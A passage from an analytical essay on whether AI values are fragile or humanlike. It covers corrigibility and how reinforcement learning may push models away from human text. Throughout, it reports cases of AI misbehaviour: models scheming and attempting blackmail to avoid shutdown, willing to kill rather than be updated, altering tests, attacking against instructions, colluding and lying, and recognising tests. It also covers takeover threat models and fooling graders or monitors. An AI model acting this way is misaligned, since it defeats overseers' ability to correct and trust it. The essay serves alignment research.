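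Both calculations also assume that the optimiser takes all resources from whatever it doesn't value. A weaker optimiser, or one that optimised less hard, would leave some. So the thesis is partly about how much power a mind has and how fully it uses that power.

### Has human value already survived worse?

In the 2010 post that IEET carried, Goertzel called human value "fairly robust". He wrote that it had changed over time and already took several forms, and he expected it to keep changing along with AGI. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine must copy our present values exactly. People once approved of slavery and duelling, and few of us wish that an earlier century had fixed its values permanently.

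But the people whose values changed so much all had human brains. No culture has lacked boredom or consciousness, so we can't learn from history what happens when a mind lacks one of them. Goertzel's evidence covers only minds inside Yudkowsky's dot, and the mind without boredom is just outside it.

Readers tested the thesis from other directions in the discussion under the 2009 essay, which opens with the question *What is human morals and metamorals?* Robin Hanson, who still disagreed after reading the whole series, asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values at all. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. He roughly estimated that an evolved alien had a medium chance of sharing our kind of boredom, and that a machine designed to make paperclips had a low one. A language model fits neither category,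 since it didn't evolve but was trained on an enormous amount of text by people who experience boredom.

Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) relies more on this kind of starting point. He expects AGIs to be our "mind children", which begin with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. He also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, on the grounds that mammals are warmer towards others than reptiles are and humans sympathise more widely than most other mammals. The comparison is a little selective, since it leaves out that humans also invented factory farming.

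A better reason for hope is that a small target can still be likely to be hit, which is the same point that weakened the counting arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

Yudkowsky and Soares now think developers have so little control over an AI's values that those values are unlikely to end up nearly right. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they repeat the boredom example but say they don't consider it a plausible outcome. They argue that engineers who could give a superintelligence every good value except a love of novelty could almost surely also stop it from acting before they had finished. They expect something much further from human.

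The supplement applies the old argument to a more modest hope, that an AI might care about us slightly and leave us a billionth of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there are many ways to care slightly. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, alter people to suit its other preferences, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise mainly for them. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts.

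### Three ways to miss

A nearly human AI could go wrong in at least three ways:

- It has a humanlike mind with a part missing, such as boredom.
- It has a complete humanlike mind and a bad character.
- It has an ordinary human character and extraordinary power.

The boredom argument covers only the danger of leaving out a human trait. A cruel fanatic gets bored, enjoys music and may be devoted to his friends. Even if he lacks sympathy for his victims, spite and vengeance are ordinary human motives, and a more complete copy of a person would include them too. Language models are especially exposed to this danger because they learn to play villains and everyone else from the same text. S.K., a reader who answered *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* point by point, remarks that if AIs do have human drives, aligning them could be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism.

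It is harder to say whether extraordinary power would make a nearly human model unsafe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent. S.K. replies that one superintelligent human couldn't kill everybody else and then run a civilisation alone. That person would need many allies who understood and agreed with them, and S.K. expects AIs to coordinate like this much more easily.

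In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too, and if people can't, we are lost anyway. But the AGIs would need our better social motives, which nobody knows how to program. "People" also shouldn't be taken to mean any one person, since whatever good futures humans have achieved so far came from many people who could stop one another.

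The general theory behind fragility applies to nearly human models, and perhaps to more cases than its supporters would like. It holds that two similar sets of values can recommend very different worlds when someone optimises hard enough for each. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that this should also apply to small differences between two humans, or between one person's values now and in twenty years. Your neighbour's values may be too different from yours for you to hand them control of the universe, even though they are safe to live beside.

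### "Alien drives" or "distinctly human"?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's methods miss by a long way, existing models ought to show it. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, they list six kinds of evidence:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, and tried blackmail.
- Nine out of ten models in a hypothetical scenario were willing to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
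- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions.

They conclude that "this long list of cases look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that every item is "distinctly human", and so is better evidence for human drives. They add that such behaviour is rare. Three of the items show that calling the drives "alien" or "human" predicts little.

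Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a program return the exact values a test checked for, without solving the general problem, and sometimes it altered the test. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot. Many students have done the same, but a system trained on no human text would also learn to cheat if its grader rewarded cheating. Both sides accept that developers reward things they didn't intend to, and this case is good evidence of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu themselves count reward hacking and sycophancy among the most plausible future risks.

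Blackmail to avoid shutdown looks more like a success for the pessimists, who had long argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. But they had mainly been talking about far more capable machines, and a commenter under Carlsmith's essay doubts that Yudkowsky or Soares expected bad cases so early. Anthropic has since found that Claude's behavior in one test depended partly on the name of the AI in the scenario. This gives some support to the "human drives" explanation, because an alien desire to survive shouldn't depend much on the model's name. Still, nobody in the "human drives" camp seems to have forecast blackmail either.

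The character Grok played in its outburst was obviously human, but its sudden switch into that character was not. S.K. reports that Grok's instructions had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and objects that hardly any ordinary person would respond by playing Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares care more about the switch. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they write that the important thing is "the machinery that picks which mask to put forward". Evidence about the characters a model plays can't settle what that machinery is like.

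The supplement describes a better candidate for an alien drive outside its list of six. GPT-5 sometimes writes tortured, obscure prose that other models rate as excellent. A model's taste presumably agrees with ours fairly well on ordinary text, but here it seems to differ from ours at the extreme, much as you would expect from the fragility argument. S.K. adds the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models developed, which people have struggled to explain. Neither behavior is life-threatening, but both are stranger than cheating.

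Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that no good behaviour seems to count against the alien theory. By the same logic, they say, a colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour because developers train models to look friendly. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they argue that even Claude's resistance to being made harmful is weak evidence of alignment, because a model that valued some brittle substitute for harmlessness would also resist.

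Carlsmith thinks some pessimists count bad behaviour as evidence for alien motives but don't count its absence as evidence against them. If one is evidence, the other must be too, although the two needn't be equally strong. Suppose a model with alien drives has a 10% chance of causing a scandal in any month, and a decent model has a 2% chance. A scandal multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 5. A quiet month multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so it takes around 19 quiet months to cancel one scandal. Pessimists may therefore give a scandal more weight than a quiet month, but they must give the quiet month some weight.

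Carlsmith thinks misbehaving models have so far mostly pursued aims we can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in operation. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. The attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026 fits this pattern if AISI's researchers are right that the model was probably trying to complete its exercise. But Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the underlying motives are alien, and most of his essay is about whether that would doom us.

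### Does an obedient machine need to be human?

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, accepts value fragility for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that shapes the whole future according to its own values and accepts no correction. He agrees that a sovereign's values would have to be more or less exactly right. He also notes that a sovereign with perfect values would still take over the world, even though it would rule well.

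He would rather developers build AI that follows instructions safely, without resisting shutdown or seizing power. This is close to what alignment researchers call corrigible AI. The motives that matter most in such an AI are about actions, and only indirectly about outcomes. For example, an agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world.

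Carlsmith argues that motives of this kind can be somewhat alien and still work. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. The second AI will behave differently in some situations, but it may never meet them, and the differences may not be dangerous. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases. He compares this with an image classifier that is wrong about some bizarre pictures of cats but still sorts new photographs reliably. If you search for the most catlike image possible, however, any flaw in the classifier's concept of a cat may dominate the result. A sovereign searches for an extreme in this way, while an obedient AI mostly has to sort acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

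The difference shrinks if the obedient AI is also searching hard for ways to reach a goal. People will want AIs that can, say, make them money over several years, and breaking rules often helps with that. An AI that won't take one forbidden route may then find a similar one that its rules don't quite cover, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. Suppose that each dangerous route has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of slipping past the AI's scruples, independently of the others. If there are $n$ such routes, then

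$$P(\text{at least one gets through}) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chance is about 10% for 10 routes, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000. Real routes aren't independent, but the calculation shows why Carlsmith wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as what it is willing to do. Slightly alien scruples may be good enough for a machine with a few dangerous options but not for one with thousands.

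The strength of an AI's scruples also matters. If they are too weak, the AI will override them when enough is at stake, and if they are absolute, it may become obsessed with avoiding anything that could count as a lie. Mythos 5 is an example of the first problem. An explicit instruction not to attack didn't always stop it, which is far from good enough for a machine that could do irreversible damage.

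The commenter under Carlsmith's essay suspects that rules of this sort will stay shallow. On this view, people follow such rules partly because they want to think well of themselves, whereas developers mostly train AI to get results. The rules would then be external constraints that the AI is trying to get past. Carlsmith agrees that the tension is real, but he says nobody has properly argued that corrigibility is fragile, by showing that a slight error in an AI's rules would probably lead it to seize power. The boredom argument doesn't show this, because it is about which world an AI would like best.

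So a limited, obedient system escapes the 2009 argument, but only while it remains limited and obedient. Carlsmith still calls it extremely scary to rely on powerful machines with strange motives, and wants to use the early ones to find a safer way to build their successors. Obedience also gives extraordinary power to whoever instructs the system, someone with an ordinary human character. In 2010, Goertzel was already more worried about this than about runaway machines. He feared that "nasty humans" would take early AGIs and use them for massive destruction.

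## Does the resemblance last as training moves away from human text?

A kind, humanlike machine, like Carlsmith's obedient one, is safe only while it stays that way. The last of the old replies to the AGI researchers is that it won't stay that way. This reply was originally about a machine that rewrites itself, but now it is mainly about how developers train models.

### A machine that rewrites itself

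The original version combines two of the premises Goertzel listed in 2010, fragile values and a hard takeoff. In it, an AGI with roughly humanlike values improves itself, uses its greater intelligence to improve itself again, and quickly becomes something that has little respect for human values and that people have little hope of stopping.

The claim that real designs are not arbitrary rests on three reasons: people choose the design, build the machine within tight limits, and teach it with great care. All three may apply to the first machine but stop applying to later ones if each machine writes its own successor. The machine would then make the design choices itself, it might find much better ways to use the hardware, and nobody would have time to teach the result.

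A machine that wants people to flourish may not be able to pass that goal on to its successors. It would want to, since a successor with other aims would do less for people. But developers can't reliably check what goals their own models have, and an AI that built its successor by similar methods would have the same trouble. Goertzel thought his GOLEM design might lead to a provably safe AGI that would never stray far from its initial goal, but he admitted in the post IEET published that the design would need far too much computing power to be practical.

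Goertzel mainly disputed the speed of takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual, so people could start with artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

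He was roughly right about the order of events, since developers had years to study weaker language models before they had very capable ones. But that experience is useful only if later systems have roughly the same goals as the earlier ones. The current version of the reply gives a reason to doubt that they will, even without a sudden takeoff.

### What each kind of training rewards

Suppose that people continue a certain sentence with the word $w$ with probability $h(w)$, and that a model gives the same word probability $p(w)$. The model's average penalty in pretraining is then

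$$-\sum_w h(w)\ln p(w) \;=\; H + \sum_w h(w)\ln\frac{h(w)}{p(w)}$$

Here $H$ is a fixed amount that comes from people's own unpredictability. The second term is zero if the model's probabilities match people's exactly, and positive otherwise. Pretraining therefore always pushes a model towards writing what people would write, although the model may produce that text by a process unlike a person's.

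Reinforcement learning maximises a score, $R$, and human writing doesn't appear in that goal at all. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving the answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The human starting point remains as $\pi_0$, but the score reweights it exponentially. Suppose a model can either do a task honestly or use a trick that fools the grader and scores one point more.

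| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Final chance of the trick, if it starts at 1 in 100 | Final chance, if it starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A trick that decent people rarely use stays rare for longer, but it still becomes dominant if the training pressure is strong enough. The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that the model tries the trick during training. A model can't be rewarded for something it never tries, so a humanlike start also helps by limiting what the model tries. Training also doesn't favour the trick if the grader recognises it.

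A game-playing program can start from random parameters and learn without any human games. It begins by placing Go stones more or less anywhere, then plays against itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Anthropic cites work from 2017 in which this method reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. Anything these programs have in common with human players must come from the game. But they contain no information about people, so they can't show how a model that has learned a great deal about people will treat them after a lot of reinforcement learning.

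Two other changes make training less directly dependent on human writing. Models now learn heavily from text that they or other models wrote, and AI helps to build its successors, as Anthropic's research agents did when they found better training methods in August 2026. Machine-written text isn't necessarily less humanlike, since the models that produce it learned from human writing. Whether the resemblance lasts through many rounds of such training depends on what developers or their automatic graders keep. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out that information about earlier chatbots now gets into the pretraining text and influences the characters of later ones. Over several generations, this could produce a stable idea of what an AI assistant is like, which might preserve a good character or a bad habit.

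### Does post-training draw out abilities or add them?

Drift would be a smaller worry if post-training added very little, because more of the finished system would then come from pretraining. Anthropic describes the view that post-training adds little as common among developers. For example, a pretrained model can already write excellent code but often doesn't, because excellent code isn't always the most likely continuation. Training it to write well draws out an ability it already had.

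The evidence is mixed. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining text. It also cites a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues, in which small pretrained models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which Donoway and colleagues also published in 2025, shows that training very few parameters can draw out an ability. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement that full training gives, and training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters can't hold much of a new skill, so most of the ability must already have been in the network.

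Test scores alone can't tell the two cases apart. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and both can improve with more data. They propose to measure how much a model had to learn:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

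Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. With losses in bits, the total estimates how much useful information the model took from the data.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish, after 1,000 examples, with a loss of 0.1. The first reaches that loss after five examples, so its total is $5 \times 1.9$, or about 10 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its total is about 950 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but the first mostly needed a hint about what to do, while the second had to learn how to do it. *Bits That Count* (2026) found this pattern in real models across tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information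 than teaching a new one, and sometimes a single example was enough.

So post-training can both draw out existing abilities and teach new ones, and the balance depends on the task and the amount of training. But these experiments concern abilities, and a model could learn chess from scratch without acquiring new goals. Character may also take little training to change, as it did in Betley's models. Even if post-training only draws out what a model learned from human text, the result could be terrible, though in a recognisably human way.

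### A year of much heavier training

Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, which gave the persona theory a rough test. Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote in February 2026 that they had "not intuitively found" the theory any worse at predicting how assistants behave. This is some evidence, since they know these models far better than most people do, but it is only their impression of how well their own theory did over one year.

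They also gave reasons why the theory might weaken. If post-training can teach a model anything from scratch, much more of it would give the model more chances to develop goals that belong to none of its characters. So far developers have mostly rewarded things a helpful person might do in conversation, and a network can do those most easily by reusing what it knows about people. That might change if developers trained a model to interpret industrial sensors or genomic data, or to run machinery in hundreds of factories at once, because no human character's habits would be much use for those tasks.

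The drift might also be hard to detect. If developers trained an assistant to keep users engaged, one of Anthropic's examples, the network might switch to whichever character kept a particular user talking. Every reply would sound human, and none of the characters would need to want the user's attention.

### Byrnes's ruthless superintelligence

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) predicts something much worse than gradual drift. When his imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI) talks about picking a random mind, Byrnes answers that minds don't appear out of nowhere. He therefore accepts Goertzel's old point, and argues from how particular algorithms work.

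Byrnes starts from what a superintelligence would have to do without help, such as found and run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. Nobody does these things by acting at random, so something must explain how the AI finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

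Byrnes says language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and they aren't ruthless because those people mostly aren't. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are consequentialist, so they search for any means that works. Under them, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans are consequentialists too, but Byrnes thinks our evolved social drives keep most of us from being ruthless.

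To show why language models can't rely on imitation forever, he imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science with nobody supplying the answers. For the models to do the same, they would need a way to select which of their new ideas to keep, or errors would accumulate until the whole system broke down. He argues that this has to be some test of what works. Over the centuries, knowledge that passed the test would replace what the models had learned from human text, and they would lose the niceness that came from that text. He concludes that either language models never reach superintelligence and a more ruthless kind of AI does, or somebody modifies them until they are ruthless too.

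Several readers doubted the first step. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so Byrnes should be less sure that abilities come mostly from imitation. Since he wrote the post in February 2026, models have gone well beyond existing human work in some fields, notably mathematics. These advances don't refute him, because thousands of years of unaided progress would be a much greater achievement. But they make his second possibility, in which language models themselves go far beyond human data, more pressing than the one he considers more likely.

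The best reply came from a commenter who put the chance of "nice AIs" above 50%. Developers could keep training a model's character as long as it keeps learning. The model could also interpret new experience through the values it already has, as people do, and check its own conduct against them.

Byrnes answered that character training works because, in human text, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. If everybody who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had then told a lie, training a model on a promise of honesty would teach it to lie. So the further a model moves from its pretraining, the less we should expect character training to work. Developers could instead use a separate, unchanging judge, but under strong training pressure the model would learn to fool the judge, and gentle pressure would eventually be too weak to correct the model's drift.

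This is a good argument against correcting a model that has already drifted far. It is weaker against correcting small changes as they happen, while the model still understands honesty in the ordinary way. The outcome then depends on how fast a model drifts and how fast developers can correct it, and Byrnes estimates neither. He also concedes that he is discussing a vague, hypothetical system that he doesn't think anyone can build from language models. He seems too confident given that concession, though his view hasn't changed much. In June 2026, he still saw good reasons to expect a scheming, ruthless superintelligence unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough (Byrnes, 2026, *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*).

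### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano worries about the kind of training that developers already use. He helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control the Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

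Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that Christiano thinks they are learning to game the grading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10% and said AI companies should stop their work on better algorithms now.

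These are one expert's estimates, and other well-informed people give very different ones. But the mechanism is the one in the table of tricks and penalties, and researchers have already seen models cheat their graders. It is still uncertain how much this cheating extends to the rest of a model's behavior. A model may cheat on programming tests and still care about people in other ways, as many human cheats do.

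Observing a model's behaviour often isn't enough to tell whether it comes from human text or from later training. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business and told it to maximise profits, the model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. It may have learned this from text about businesspeople, or from training that rewarded results.

### How one could measure drift

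A fairly direct test would start with two models that differ only in their pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* provides a suitable pair, one trained with added stories of well-behaved AIs and one without. The two still made different choices after identical post-training, though that post-training was presumably light by the standards of the biggest developers. A researcher could give both models increasing amounts of the same reinforcement learning, save copies along the way, and compare how they behave at each stage on tasks where cheating scores better than honest work.

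If the gap between the two models stayed about the same, the text they read early in training would still be influencing them. If the gap shrank steadily, the score would increasingly be determining their behavior instead. That would be fine if both models were becoming honest, but much more worrying if the well-read model gradually came to cheat as often as the other.

Donoway's measure could add a second check. At each stage, the researcher would train a copy of the model to behave decently again and record how many bits of information that took. A number that stayed low would suggest that the decent character was still there and easy to bring back, while a rising one would suggest that the model was losing it. The measure gives little weight to rare behavior, so a model that cheats once in 10,000 tasks would look almost perfect.

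Byrnes has listed results that would confuse him, which is weaker than saying they would change his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from random parameters, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning turned into gibberish unlike any human language and the model still behaved well. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the pretrained model had essentially no chance of giving, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. Either of the last two results would show that a model had moved far from human text, and the gibberish result would also show that good behaviour can survive the move.

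Developers may soon be unable to rely on reading models' reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A test of drift would therefore have to depend mostly on models' behaviour, but newer models are also better at detecting tests. If both models in the experiment learned to recognise the test, neither would cheat during it, and the researcher would record the lack of a difference between them as a success.
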